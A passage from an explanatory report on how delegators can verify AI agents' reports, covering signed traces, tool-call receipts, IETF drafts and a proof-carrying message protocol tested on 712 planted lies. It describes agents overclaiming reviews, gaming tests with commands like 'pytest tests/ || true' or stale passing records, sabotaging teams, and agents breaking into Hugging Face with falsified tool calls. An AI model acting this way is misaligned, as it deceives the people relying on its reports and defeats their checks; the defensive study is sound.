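A delegation record may also have to show what the original delegator allowed. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested this in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* with an invented health insurance claim. A patient's agent issues an authorisation with a maximum amount, a hospital's agent passes it on, and an insurer's agent decides whether to pay. Each agent signs its own requests with a private key. A keyed hash protects the authorisation itself, using a secret key shared by every agent that creates or checks authorisations.

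The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including altered amounts, impersonated senders and resent requests. It missed one in which someone added the power to approve reimbursements to the authority the patient's agent had passed to the hospital. The software checked that the right agents appeared in the right order, but not whether the authority had grown along the way.

In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent dishonestly changed the limit from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000, recomputed the keyed hash with the shared secret and signed the new request with its own key. The request passed the checks on its sender, integrity and delegation path. Keyed hashes have this weakness because anyone who holds the shared secret can recompute them. If the patient's agent had signed the limit with its own private key, the hospital could still have lied about the treatment but could not have changed the limit.

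### A signed trace of a task passed from agent to agent

The *Verified Execution Trace*, the protocol that Laws and colleagues published in November 2026, starts with such a signature. The user signs the task, a deadline and a list of agents allowed to work on it. Each agent then does what it can and passes the rest to another agent, with a signed message that states what it did and what remains. For the file review, the trace might look like this:

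```
message 0   user to A:   task: review 40 files
                         signed by user
message 1   A to B:      done: files 1-20, one defect
                         left: files 21-40
                         hash of message 0, signed by A
message 2   B to user:   result: all 40 files reviewed, two defects
                         hash of message 1, signed by B
```

Every message also carries the task's identifier, the time, the step number, the deadline and the list of allowed agents. Before starting work, B checks the signatures and hashes and confirms that the message is addressed to it and that both agents are on the list. It then compares the deadline and the list with what the user signed. It also checks the time and the step number, and rejects any step of this task that it has already accepted. B can check either A's signature alone or the whole trace. Laws and colleagues recommend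 checking the whole trace, because the cryptography takes negligible time compared with the language models.

If A signs two different versions of message 1 and sends one to B and the other to C, an auditor who receives both can prove that A broke the rules. Other violations are harder to attribute to one agent. When B reports that A's signature is invalid, A may have sent a bad message or B may be making a false accusation, so the auditor names both as suspects.

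The researchers tested 13 attacks on teams of four agents. Each agent held part of the information needed to answer a question, and one randomly chosen agent was malicious. The table shows six of the attacks, with GPT-6.1-sol used for both the agents and the auditor. The effects are for runs in which the task reached the malicious agent.

| What the malicious agent does | Effect | Runs in which the auditor's suspects included it |
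|---|---|---|
| Returns a wrong answer | Fails 100% of tasks that honest agents had solved | 100% |
| Tells an honest agent to return a wrong answer | Fails 86% | 99% |
| Passes on a false intermediate result | Fails 46% | 83% |
| Rewrites the user's task | Fails 100% | 100%, with two suspects each time |
| Always passes the task to the least capable agent | 6.7 times as many steps, 2.7 times as long | 92% |
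| Asks another agent for its stored memories | Obtains 94% of the relevant ones | 100% |

Signatures and hashes alone exposed four of the 13 attacks while the task was still running, including the one that rewrites the task, because those attacks alter something that another party has signed. The other nine follow the protocol, so detecting them depended on the language model that reads the trace.

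An agent that forwards a task without working on it also follows the protocol. The message format lets an agent leave the "done" field empty because an honest agent may see that another is better suited to the job. The agent still signs the empty field, so the trace at least shows that it did nothing. To tell laziness or sabotage from good judgement, the auditor has to consider whom the agent chose instead.

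In the attack where the agent always chose the weakest of the other agents, the auditor's success depended heavily on its instructions. It identified the culprit in 92% of runs when told to look for an adversary trying to cause wrong answers, delays or leaks. With a standard prompt that asked which agent had made a mistake, it did so in 30% of runs, compared with 25% for a random guess among four agents.

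The overall figure of 98% is the rate at which the auditor includes the right agent among its suspects in runs known to contain an attack. Laws and colleagues told the auditor that exactly one agent was malicious and that it had to name one even if none stood out, so it would also name an agent in every run where all the agents were honest. The researchers intend it for cases where the user already suspects that something went wrong, and the results are good for that purpose. But a delegator cannot use it to decide whether to accept a report that looks normal.

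### "All 40 files reviewed", validly signed

The review firm's valid signature on "all 40 files reviewed" shows only that the firm's key signed those words and that nobody has changed them since. A signing program takes only the message and the private key as inputs, so the signature would still verify if the sub-agent had opened none of the files.

Strictly, the delegator learns even less about who is responsible. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a signature as certifying that the sender knew a certain key, which a thief may also know. Stronger proof of identity would still not show whether the report is true. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, says that a record of where an agent came from cannot prove that the agent behaves as the person it acts for intended.

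The Verified Execution Trace does not close this gap. In the example above, A writes its own "done" field, so if it opened only five files and wrote "files 1-20", every signature and hash would still be correct. The language model that audits the trace is given the task each agent received, the work it chose to do, its result and what it passed on. Its only record of files opened or commands run is what the agent wrote.

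Laws and colleagues also did not test an overclaim of this kind. Their closest attack was the false intermediate result, which was also the hardest for the auditor. Even there, the agents' answers drew on facts that they shared in their messages, so a false result could conflict with something else in the trace. A delegator of code reviews would lack this advantage, because a false "no defects in files 1-20" may conflict with nothing until someone opens the files.

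In the tests of *PCM* (2026), a protocol that attaches log records to claims, checking only the sender's signature let through 643 of 712 lies.

A valid signature can also mislead when its owner is honest. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of widely used software packages, all with valid signed records of their origin. According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for records of how software was built, the attackers had run their own code inside the legitimate build system and taken its signing credential. The records correctly named the builder, the source repository and the build process.

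The runtime plays the same role in output signing as the builder does in that case. If the sub-agent can run commands on the machine that holds the signing key, a hijacked sub-agent may be able to steal the key or get the runtime to sign arbitrary content. SLSA recommends keeping the key where the build steps cannot reach it, and a deployer can do the same by running the signer on a separate machine. The runtime would then sign only what the sub-agent actually released, though that could still be a false report.

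An honest runtime carries out the sub-agent's tool calls, so it could detect that no file was opened. The output signature doesn't include this information, but the runtime could also sign a receipt for each tool call.

### What attribution is good for

Defenders of signing can reply that it is meant to help the delegator after a false report has been discovered by other means, not to prove that the work happened. Suppose the payments company releases the code and file 17 contains an obvious security hole. A signature stops the review firm from claiming that it never sent the report, or that its version listed file 17 as unread. Signing also protects an honest firm. Birkholz and colleagues point out that nobody can frame an issuer for statements it did not make, as long as the issuer keeps control of its keys.

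Signed delegation records help assign blame to the right agent. When a malicious agent tells an honest one to return a wrong answer, the signature on the answer points to the honest agent. The trace also contains the instruction, and the auditor found the agent that gave it in 99% of runs.

Once the delegator knows who is at fault, it can revoke that deployer's key, and its software will reject anything the key signs afterward. Revocation makes older reports harder to judge. If a thief had the key for a month, the signatures do not show which of that month's reports are genuine. A deployer that regrets a report can also claim that someone stole its key. Entering each report in an append-only log when it arrives helps after a real theft, because reports logged before the theft remain credible. It doesn't help much against a false claim, because the deployer can say the theft happened before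 the report it regrets.

Signatures also let a delegator keep a history for each deployer. This could resolve cases where the auditor has two suspects, since an agent that misbehaves with many partners will keep appearing as a suspect while its partners change. Laws and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. It works only if a deployer with a bad history can't easily return under a new name, which depends on who controls the key registry.

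The main difficulty in applying any of these remedies to overclaims is that someone first has to discover that the report was false. Skipping a file usually has no visible consequences, so a firm that skips files may have as clean a record as one that reads them. A delegator who catches one firm may also not find a better one, since every model in OverclaimBench misled the user in more than half of its incomplete reviews, and competing firms may well be running the same few models. A record of each deployer's history is more informative if deployers differ in how carefully they check their own agents, which gives a firm that does check a reason to want its name on the report.

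## Receipts for tool calls, signed by the runtime or by the service called

A *receipt* is a signed record that a particular action, usually a tool call, took place with given inputs and outputs. Receipts can reveal a skipped file, which a signature on the final report can't. If the review firm claims 40 files but supplies receipts for 31, the payments company can see the gap without repeating the review. How far the company can trust the receipts depends on who signs them. Three recent designs use different signers: the runtime, the service that the agent called, and an outside notary that takes part in the agent's encrypted connection.

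### The runtime signs

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system in which the runtime issues the receipts. Zero-knowledge proofs show that a model's computation ran correctly, but Basu objects that a correct computation can still produce a false statement.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to look for messages from Alice. The model requests an email search, and the runtime runs it, finds three messages and stores a receipt. In slightly simplified form:

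```
id:            r-58
tool:          email_search
input hash:    hash(search terms)
output hash:   hash(search results)
result count:  3
facts:         sender Alice, subject "Deadline update"
time:          14:02:10
signature:     HMAC of id, tool, both hashes and time
```

The signature is a keyed hash, and the model never has the key. The runtime passes the search results and the receipt's id to the model and instructs it to tag each factual claim in its answer with a type and a supporting receipt. The types come from Nyāya, a classical Indian school of philosophy that classified the sources of knowledge. They cover direct tool results, inferences, comparisons, claims from outside sources, statements that nothing was found, and claims with no evidence.

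The model writes "you have 3 emails from Alice" and tags it as direct tool output, citing receipt r-58. A checking program looks up r-58, verifies its signature, and compares the number with the result count and the name with the stored facts. The comparison would fail if the model had written "5 emails", and the lookup would fail if it had cited r-99, which doesn't exist. If the model writes "Alice seems worried about the deadline", which is an inference, the program can confirm only that there are emails from Alice.

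Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the signature formula in the paper covers neither the count nor the facts. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change a result count from 3 to 5, and the signature would still verify. The altered count would no longer fit the output hash, but only a verifier with the original search results could detect the mismatch. Including both fields in the signed data would fix this.

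### A benchmark of planted errors

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 synthetic answers in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct. The other 1,200 contained errors Basu had inserted, with 200 answers for each of six kinds of error.

| Inserted error | What exposes it | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never happened | No receipt has that id | 94.2% |
| Wrong count | The result count in the receipt | 87.6% |
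| Wrong fact, such as another sender's name | The facts in the receipt | 89.1% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | A result count above zero | 91.3% |
| Inference presented as direct tool output | The model's tag and a rough comparison with the facts | 82.3% |
| Web source the agent never fetched | Fetching the address again | 78.4% |

The checks added about 12 milliseconds per answer and raised false alarms on 4% of correct answers. The best alternative Basu tried, a small classifier based on text features, caught 68% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct answers. NabaOS's results also varied less between languages, because the receipt for a search is the same whether the answer is in English or Hindi.

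The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, which matches the average of its results by language. But the six kinds of error are equally common, and their detection rates average only 87%, so the two figures cannot both be right for the same 1,200 answers. The program also missed 5.8% of the invented tool calls, which is puzzling because looking up an id that does not exist should always fail. Presumably the program sometimes fails to find the claim in the text.

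A larger problem is that the inserted errors match what the checks look for. To simulate an invented tool call, Basu added a reference to an id with no receipt. A real agent that reports a test run it never made may cite no id, or may cite a genuine receipt for something else, such as a directory listing. The program catches most errors of the six forms in the benchmark, but the benchmark does not measure what share of an agent's own false claims take those forms. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler and differently distributed.

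NabaOS's warnings would also be less reliable if errors were rarer. Two thirds of the benchmark answers contain an error. If only one in twenty did, NabaOS would flag about 45 of the 50 faulty answers in every 1,000 and wrongly flag 38 of the other 950, so nearly half of its warnings would be wrong.

The tags are another weakness, because the model itself uses them to state where its claims come from. About 92% of answers from Claude models included the tags, 88% from GPT-4 and 85% from open-weight models. NabaOS treats an answer without tags as having no evidence, which is safe but gives the delegator little information. The program can still compare counts and look up ids without tags, but it relies heavily on the tags to separate inference from observation. If a model tagged every claim as direct tool output, the program would often accept its guesses as facts.

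Omissions are harder still to detect for a system that checks the claims in an answer against receipts. Many incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench didn't mention what they had not covered, so they contained no false statement to check. A delegator who knows which 40 files the sub-agent should have opened can instead compare the receipts directly with that list.

NabaOS can issue receipts only for calls that its own runtime executes. If another system runs the agent, Basu instead checks the result by fetching the cited web pages again, repeating calculations, looking for impossible dates and consulting independent sources. None of these checks would show whether the review firm's agent opened file 17. The firm could run NabaOS itself and send the receipts, but then it would hold the key and could produce a receipt for any call it liked.

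### The service signs

If the sub-agent reads the 40 files from a code-hosting service, that service can also record which files it sent, and the review firm doesn't control the service. Figuera (2026) proposes in *Notarized Agents* that such services sign the receipts. Figuera designed the protocol, Sello, for cases where an attacker may control both the agent and the operator's whole infrastructure.

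Figuera calls the person or company for whom the agent acts its *owner*. In the file review, the payments company can take this role by giving the review firm's agent an access token for its code. Sello then works as follows:

1. The token contains the payments company's public encryption key, and the signature of the token's issuer protects it.
2. The agent sends the token with each request. The code-hosting service verifies the token and returns the file.
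3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, a hash of the request, a hash of the response, the outcome and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the payments company can read it, and signs the encrypted receipt with its own key.
5. It submits the result to a public append-only log, along with a hash of the token.
6. The payments company searches the log for that hash, verifies the signatures and inclusion proofs, and decrypts the receipts.

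A dishonest review firm can't forge a receipt, because it lacks the service's signing key. It can't substitute its own encryption key, because that would invalidate the token, and it can't remove a receipt from the log. Figuera points out that NabaOS doesn't offer these protections, because the runtime holds the signing key and the operator controls the runtime.

Sello also limits the damage if a thief steals the service's key. The thief can put any time on a forged receipt, but the log independently records when each receipt arrived. Once the service revokes the key, the owner's software rejects every receipt that reached the log at or after revocation. Forgeries logged between the theft and the revocation still pass.

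On a laptop, Sello took about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and about 0.28 to verify one. Each signed receipt is 467 bytes, whatever the size of the file, because it contains only hashes of the data. Figuera used a simulated log inside the same program, so the timings exclude network delays. But a service can submit receipts in the background without delaying its reply to the agent. Figuera gives an informal argument for Sello's security and did not test it against attackers or with real services.

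A dishonest firm can still get receipts more easily than by forging them, using a short script that downloads all 40 files with the token and never shows them to a model. The service would correctly sign 40 receipts, each showing that someone with the token received a file. An honest agent, on the other hand, may leave only one receipt if it downloads the whole code repository in one request and then reads the files locally, because the service can't record those reads.

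### Missing receipts

An agent that makes no calls leaves no receipts, so an owner who finds an empty log can't tell whether the agent was idle or used services outside the scheme. Figuera suggests that some services could issue regular signals throughout a session, so that a gap would stand out, but notes that a dishonest operator could block those too.

This is less serious for the file review, where the payments company wants proof that the firm opened 40 files. Every missing receipt counts against the firm, so it gains nothing by hiding one. The problem matters much more when the company wants to know what the agent did not do. An agent that copies the source code to an outside server leaves no trace in the log if that server issues no receipts.

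Receipts can also be missing through no fault of the agent. The log's operator could return ten matching receipts when there are twenty, and all ten inclusion proofs would verify. Sigstore's Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference, may not support searches by token hash without extra software. A payments company that relied on an incomplete search could wrongly accuse an honest firm of skipping files. The company can avoid this by downloading the whole log and searching it locally, or services can submit each receipt to several independent logs.

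A service that colludes with the review firm can sign receipts for requests that never happened. Figuera proposes comparing receipts from different services, since a real action that involves three services should leave three records. This doesn't help with a file read, which involves only one service.

The greatest practical obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Three incentives might change this, though none exists yet on any scale: European rules that require logging for high-risk AI systems, payment systems that settle only transactions with a receipt, and customers willing to pay more for services that issue receipts.

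The problem is smaller when the delegator runs the service. If the payments company hosts its own code, it can record every file request on its server. It can trust those records without a public log or encryption, though it might want both if it later has to convince a court or an auditor.

### A notary joins the encrypted session

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) presents VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), a framework that does not need the service's cooperation. VET can combine several kinds of proof. For an agent that reaches its model and tools over the web, the paper mainly uses *web proofs*, which come from the encrypted session itself.

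Web services normally encrypt their traffic with the TLS protocol. The client and the server agree on secret keys at the start of a session and use them to encrypt and authenticate each message. Both sides have the same keys, as with a keyed hash, so the client could have written the server's reply itself. A saved copy of the session therefore doesn't prove to anyone else what the server sent.

In a web proof, the agent's operator and a notary jointly carry out the client's cryptographic steps, so neither can complete the session alone. To the server, this is an ordinary connection that requires no new software. Only the operator can read the messages, and the notary doesn't learn which server they went to. At the end, the notary signs a short value that fixes the content of the session. The operator can then reveal selected parts to a verifier and keep others hidden, such as its API key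 for the model.

The verifier compares the revealed parts with an *Agent Identity Document*, which lists the agent's model and tools, their web addresses, and the notary key to accept. The document also gives hashes of the programs that turn the agent's text into web requests and extract its answers from the replies. An operator who secretly rewrote the model's answer would fail this comparison.

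The verifier has to trust both the notary and the service. A notary that colludes with the operator can sign a conversation that never took place. Grigor and colleagues suggest dividing the notary's role among several organisations or running the notary on protected hardware. Protected hardware made a 32-message session about 12% slower in their tests.

The main alternative they tested is a proxy on protected hardware. The agent sends its request to the proxy, which forwards it to the service and signs a record of what passed through. The hardware is supposed to stop even the proxy's owner from reading or altering the traffic. The proxy is faster than a web proof, but it handles every message unencrypted. An attacker who defeats the hardware protection may be able to obtain the agent's secrets and forge records.

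The researchers measured both methods with requests of 500 bytes and replies of one kilobyte. Times are in seconds per message:

| Model | Direct call | Protected proxy | Web proof, first message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
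| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

Web proofs slow down as a conversation grows because the agent resends the whole history with each message, and the joint session must have room for all of it. Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically below three times the direct call. The average message in a session with Claude Haiku 4.5 took 4.2 seconds, which fits that description, but by the 32nd message the overhead exceeded three times the direct call for four of the five models. Summarising older parts of the conversation would reduce the overhead.

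For a code review, size is a bigger obstacle than delay. The researchers' notaries allowed 64 kilobytes in each direction per session. An agent with 100,000 tokens of source code in its context sends roughly 400 kilobytes with every request. Larger sessions are possible, but setup time grows in proportion to session size.

Web proofs suit short, valuable exchanges better. To demonstrate this, the researchers built a trading agent that gets public market data through the protected proxy and uses web proofs for its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. Each decision took 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 when the model calls also went through the proxy. The extra delay hardly matters for an agent that trades periodically, and web proofs keep its prompts and keys hidden from the proxy.

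Even with these proofs, the operator can choose what to show. It could run the trading agent ten times and publish only the decision it prefers, with a valid proof. It could also present an old proof as new, since the design has no protection against replay. Web proofs cover only web traffic, so a test suite that runs on the review firm's own machine needs another kind of evidence.

### Receipt formats at the IETF

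Receipts would be more useful if software from different companies could verify them. Several people have proposed common formats to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. These proposals are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that anyone may submit. They expire after six months unless the author updates them.

Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, lists seven parallel drafts with related formats. They differ mainly in who keeps or signs the records and in how they link records. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, gives the log to an independent custodian, while xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, allows the caller to co-sign the same record. By Sahu's account, Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent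 Action Receipts*, specifies richer records that go to a log service but that a verifier can still check offline. In Sahu's format, each receipt includes a hash of the previous one exactly as the signer wrote it, so two programs that arrange the same data differently can still agree on whether the chain is intact.

Farley (2026) points out in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* that some receipts are easy to mistake for proof that a tool call ran, when they record only that the software allowed it beforehand. An "allow" receipt for the test suite shows that the sub-agent had permission to run the tests, but the tests may never have started. The delegator needs a separate receipt, issued after the call, that records the outcome.

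A chain also can't reveal that receipts were deleted from its end. Suppose the tests pass at 14:00 and fail at 14:20, after another change. If the review firm deletes the last receipt, the remaining signatures and hashes still verify, and the chain now ends with the pass. To detect this, Farley recommends a signed record of the number of receipts and the last hash, stored where the signer cannot later change it. Sahu describes the same limit and adds that a chain can't reveal an action the signer never recorded.

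None of these formats is a standard. The IETF lists the drafts by Farley, Toraman, Emirdag and xkumakichi as individual submissions that are not yet on the path to publication as standards. The April 2026 version of Emirdag's draft was set to expire on October 15. People are still submitting new proposals. The IETF's document list for *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the working group on logs of signed statements, includes a 73-page individual draft on records of agent runs, dated November 1, 2026.

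Standards work that is not specific to agents is further along. A format for proofs from append-only logs became a published standard, RFC 9942, on June 30, 2026, according to IETF (2026) meeting slides. A proof in this format can show that a log contains a receipt, but the standard does not define what a receipt for an agent's tool call should contain.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, set out how an audit should connect a user's intent with the delegation, authorisation and actions that follow, but leave the record format to others. In May 2026 they proposed an IETF working group on the subject. In reply, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on chains in which some agents identify themselves with cookies or API keys, which suggests that ordinary practice is far from a uniform signed record.

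### Thirty-one receipts for forty files

For the 40-file review, the three designs provide different evidence about a single file:

| Design | Who signs | What a dishonest review firm needs to fake a record | What a valid record shows about file 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NabaOS | The firm's runtime | Only its own key | An honest runtime opened the file and gave the result to the model |
| Sello | The code-hosting service | The service's key or its help | Someone with the access token received the file |
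| VET, with web proofs of the calls to the model | The notary | The notary's help | The text of the file went to the model's provider |

VET comes closest to an attested transcript. The payments company already has the files, so the review firm can reveal their text in the proofs without disclosing anything new. The company can then search that text for the unique lines that OverclaimBench uses. If the size limits allowed it, this would expose a firm that downloads files without showing them to a model. It would not show whether the provider used the promised model.

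With any of the three, the delegator hashes each file on its own list before the review, then looks for a receipt with a matching output hash. If it finds matches for only 31 of 40 files, it can send the other nine back, whatever the sub-agent reported. Hashes can also reveal partial reading. If the receipt for file 22 matches a hash of the first fifty lines and not of the whole file, the sub-agent received only those lines. Matching hashes works only if the delegator knows exactly how the tool formats its output, since added line numbers would change the hash. A single command that prints ten files also produces one receipt for all ten, so the delegator may need the output itself to work out what it contained.

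An exit code of 0 on the receipt for the test run means little if the sub-agent replaced the test script with one that always succeeds. The receipt should therefore identify the command, the test files and the version of the code, and the delegator should compare all of them with its own copies.

Even 40 matching receipts show only that the text of every file reached the model. The receipt for file 17 is the same whether the model traced each function or missed the defect. Counting receipts may also become less informative once sub-agents or their operators know that delegators do it. A script can print all 40 files into the model's context in a second or two, which would produce the nine missing receipts without any more careful review.

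## Messages that carry log records: a protocol tested on 712 false claims

A delegator with receipts still has to work out which of them supports which statement in the report. Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol that Bravish Ghosh of Cygnux Labs published in October 2026, attaches the records to the statements. When a sub-agent claims that the tests passed, its message includes the log entries for the test run, and the delegator's software checks whether those entries support the claim.

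The name comes from proof-carrying code, a 1990s technique in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run, so the recipient needs only a small checker to verify it. The proof in *PCM* is evidence that someone other than the agent recorded an event, not a mathematical proof, and it is only as reliable as whoever kept the record.

### From a test run to a proven claim

Suppose the payments company makes the review firm's sub-agent work through two programs that the company runs itself. The *signer* holds the keys and keeps an append-only log. The *executor* runs commands on the sub-agent's behalf. A claim that the tests passed then takes five steps:

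1. The sub-agent asks to run `pytest tests/`, a common way to run tests in the Python language. The signer decides whether to allow the call and logs the decision. In place of the command, the log entry contains a keyed hash of it.
2. The executor runs the command and reports the result to the signer over its own authenticated connection. The signer logs the result and marks it as coming from the executor.
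3. The sub-agent writes its message and attaches the claim, the two log records and their inclusion proofs. It also attaches the secret value that lets the receiver match the command to the keyed hash.
4. The signer adds the time and a nonce, and signs the whole message. It refuses if the message names anyone else as the sender.
5. The receiver's software checks everything without contacting anyone.

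In simplified form, the claim in the message looks like this:

```
claim:     tests passed, command "pytest tests/"
record 5:  decision   shell command allowed, keyed hash of command
record 6:  result     success, reported by executor
opening:   command and secret value for record 5
proofs:    hashes linking records 5 and 6 to the log's signed root
```

In the last step, the software verifies the signature with a key it already has and confirms that the message is addressed to this receiver and is not a repeat. It recomputes the log's root from the inclusion proofs. It then checks that both records belong to the sender's own session, that the command in the log exactly matches the one in the claim, and that the executor reported success.

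Anyone with the signer's public key can run this check, whereas only a holder of the secret key can check the keyed hashes in NabaOS. The company also doesn't need outside services to issue receipts, which Sello requires. Checking a message takes about a millisecond. A message with one claim is typically 4 to 6 kilobytes, about seven to thirteen times its size without the evidence, but no language model has to read the evidence. The sub-agent waits about a second for a signed root that covers its latest records.

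### Proven, unproven and failed

Each claim is marked *proven*, *failed* or *unproven*. It is proven if the evidence verifies and a record from a source other than the agent confirms the claim. It is failed if the claim is malformed, or if the evidence doesn't verify or doesn't support the claim, for example because the executor recorded a failed test run. It is unproven if the sub-agent attached no evidence, if the only matching record is the agent's own report, or if the software can't determine whether a record matches.

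The software rejects a message that contains a failed claim. If no claim failed but at least one is unproven, it labels the message as unproven, and the receiver should treat the message as the sender's word. Ghosh suggests running these checks before the delegator's language model sees the message, so that the model reads each claim with a label such as "proven" or "the sender says".

An agent's own report is never proof. An agent that runs the tests in its own process can still send the result to the signer, which logs it and marks it as the agent's report. The agent can't pass the record off as stronger evidence by adding a different mark, because the checker reads only the field the signer sets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,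 reported that some of the transcripts METR examined afterward contained falsified tool calls.

The distinction between unproven and failed protects honest agents that have no evidence to show. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, the software labelled all 60 as unproven and rejected none. But a dishonest sub-agent whose tests failed can also attach no evidence, so that its claim is labelled unproven instead of failed. It can also write "tests pass" in the free-text part of the message, which the signature covers but no program checks.

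The delegator can deal with both by listing the claims that a given kind of message must contain. In a strict mode, the software rejects the message unless every required claim is proven. A delegator that acts on unproven messages gets little benefit from the protocol.

### Genuine records that support false claims

Much of the protocol's detail concerns what a record means. Suppose the sub-agent asks the executor to run this command:

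```
pytest tests/ || true
```

The two bars make the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) run the second command if the first one fails, and `true` is a command that always succeeds. The line therefore reports success whether or not the tests pass. The executor honestly runs it and records the success. Every signature and inclusion proof is valid, but the claim that the tests passed may still be false.

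Ghosh first tried to detect such tricks with a standard Python library that splits command lines into words, but the library sometimes parsed a command differently from the shell. If a file name ends in a `#`, for instance, the library can ignore the rest of the line as a comment, while the shell runs it. The protocol now accepts only commands that start with one of 42 listed test programs and contain none of the characters that the library and the shell could parse differently. A claim about tests that uses any other command fails, even with evidence.

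This still doesn't ensure that any tests ran. The command `go test -run NONE` selects no tests and reports success, and a configuration file the sub-agent wrote can have the same effect. So the delegator has to specify the exact command it will accept and compare the test files and settings with its own copies, as with a receipt.

Approvals raise a similar problem, because an agent chooses the names of its own calls. Suppose an agent asks to read a harmless file and names that call "refund-81-approved". Alice, a manager, approves the file read. The agent can then show a payments agent a genuine record that Alice approved "refund-81-approved". An early draft of the protocol accepted that record as proof that she had approved the refund. The current version requires three linked records: Alice's approval, the request she was answering, and the signer's decision record, which identifies the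 tool.

Even then, Alice may have approved a refund of $5 while the message asks for $50. Ghosh originally left each receiver to compare the approval with the request. In the first run of the benchmark, a receiver that relied only on the software's verdict accepted six false claims that cited approval of a smaller or different call. The sender can now claim that an approval covers the current request, and the software checks whether the tool and arguments match. One approval still covers any number of identical requests unless each has its own identifier, so an agent with approval for one $5 refund might obtain several.

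### Permission that can only shrink

The protocol also records what a sub-agent may ask for. For example, Alice might approve refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for the next hour. The signer turns this approval into a *grant*, a signed permission with those terms. If Alice allows the agent to pass the grant on, the next agent's grant must have the same limits or tighter ones. The refund limit could be lowered to $100, but it could not be raised to $300, and the restriction to order 81 could not be dropped. The signer checks each step before signing it, and the receiver checks the whole chain again.

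This addresses the attack that Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska's software missed in their insurance experiment, in which authority grew as it passed from one agent to the next. To imitate a faulty signer, Ghosh signed 11 improper grants with the real key, and the receivers rejected all of them.

Nobody can withdraw a grant once the signer has issued it, so the signer limits each one to 24 hours. Until a grant expires, a hijacked sub-agent can request anything the grant allows.

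### Ten false claims accepted

The benchmark, PCM-Lies, consists of 926 messages based on real runs of the signer. In these runs, test suites passed and failed, a local web server answered requests, programs wrote files, and accounts standing in for managers approved or refused refunds. A program recorded what happened and used that record to label each message, without consulting any of the verifiers under test.

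Of these messages, 712 are lies, which Ghosh sorted into 16 classes. Some report a test run that never took place or present a failure as a pass. Some attach an altered record, a record from another agent's session, or a proof from a different log. Others exceed the sender's authority, resend an old message, or spell a web address so that two programs read it differently. The other 214 messages include honest ones, with and without their evidence, and true statements with unusual spellings.

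The protocol rejected 626 lies, labelled 76 as unproven and accepted 10. Before the first run, Ghosh had written down four predictions:

| Prediction | Result | Met |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts no lies | It accepted 10 of 712 (1.4%) | No |
| It proves at least 99% of honest claims that have attested evidence | It proved 76 of 78 (97.4%) | No |
| It never proves a claim that rests only on the agent's own report | All 72 were unproven | Yes |
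| Two separately written verifiers agree on every message | They agreed on all 926 | Yes |

All ten accepted lies relied on *stale evidence*, a true record of an event that a later event has undone. In five of them, a test suite passed, the code changed, the suite failed, and the sender attached the record of the earlier pass. In the other five, an agent wrote a file twice and cited the first version. The protocol accepted these messages because it has no rule against citing an old success.

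The two honest claims that the protocol failed to prove, and therefore rejected, were about reaching a website. The site answered with error 404, which means it has no such page. An agent that gets this answer has reached the site, but the executor records any error as a failed call.

The 1.4% figure depends on the mix of lies. Ghosh included ten that relied on stale evidence in this way, and the protocol accepted all of them. In ordinary programming, agents run tests and then edit the code many times a day, so outdated test passes could easily make up more than 10 in 712 false claims. The other lies are also constructed, and cover the methods of deception that Ghosh thought of. The benchmark does not measure how often real agents use each method.

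Ghosh also used the benchmark to revise the protocol. In the first run, the protocol accepted 23 of 687 lies (3.3%), and 13 of those did not involve stale evidence. Six were the mismatched approvals. The other seven used an odd spelling of a numerical internet address, `0127.0.0.1`, which meant one address under the specification but led the test computer to connect to another. Ghosh fixed both problems, added 47 messages to test the fixes, and ran the benchmark again on largely the same material. The second run shows that the fixes work on known attacks, but the first is probably a better guide to how the protocol would handle untried ones.

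The agreement between the verifiers has similar limits. In the first run they disagreed on five messages, all involving a number too large for ordinary software to represent, and a stricter rule resolved the disagreement. The verifiers share no code, but both come from the same project, so they could contain the same misreading of what a claim should mean. Their agreement is still useful because a sender could otherwise look for the more lenient verifier.

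The strictness that produces this agreement also leads the protocol to reject some honest messages. Of 35 true statements with unusual spellings, it accepted five and rejected 18. Some of the rejected messages, for example, contained a whole number written as 12000.0, and others gave a file's location through a shortcut. An honest agent can usually correct the spelling and resend the message.

### What other agent protocols let through

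Ghosh ran the same messages through models of six existing protocols. The table shows how many lies each protocol accepted, and the headings give the size of each group. The groups are false claims about events, forged or borrowed evidence, false authority, and messages resent or sent to the wrong receiver. The last column also includes 115 lies of other kinds, mostly misleading spellings.

| Protocol | Events (192) | Evidence (265) | Authority (90) | Delivery (50) | All lies (712) |
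|---|---|---|---|---|---|
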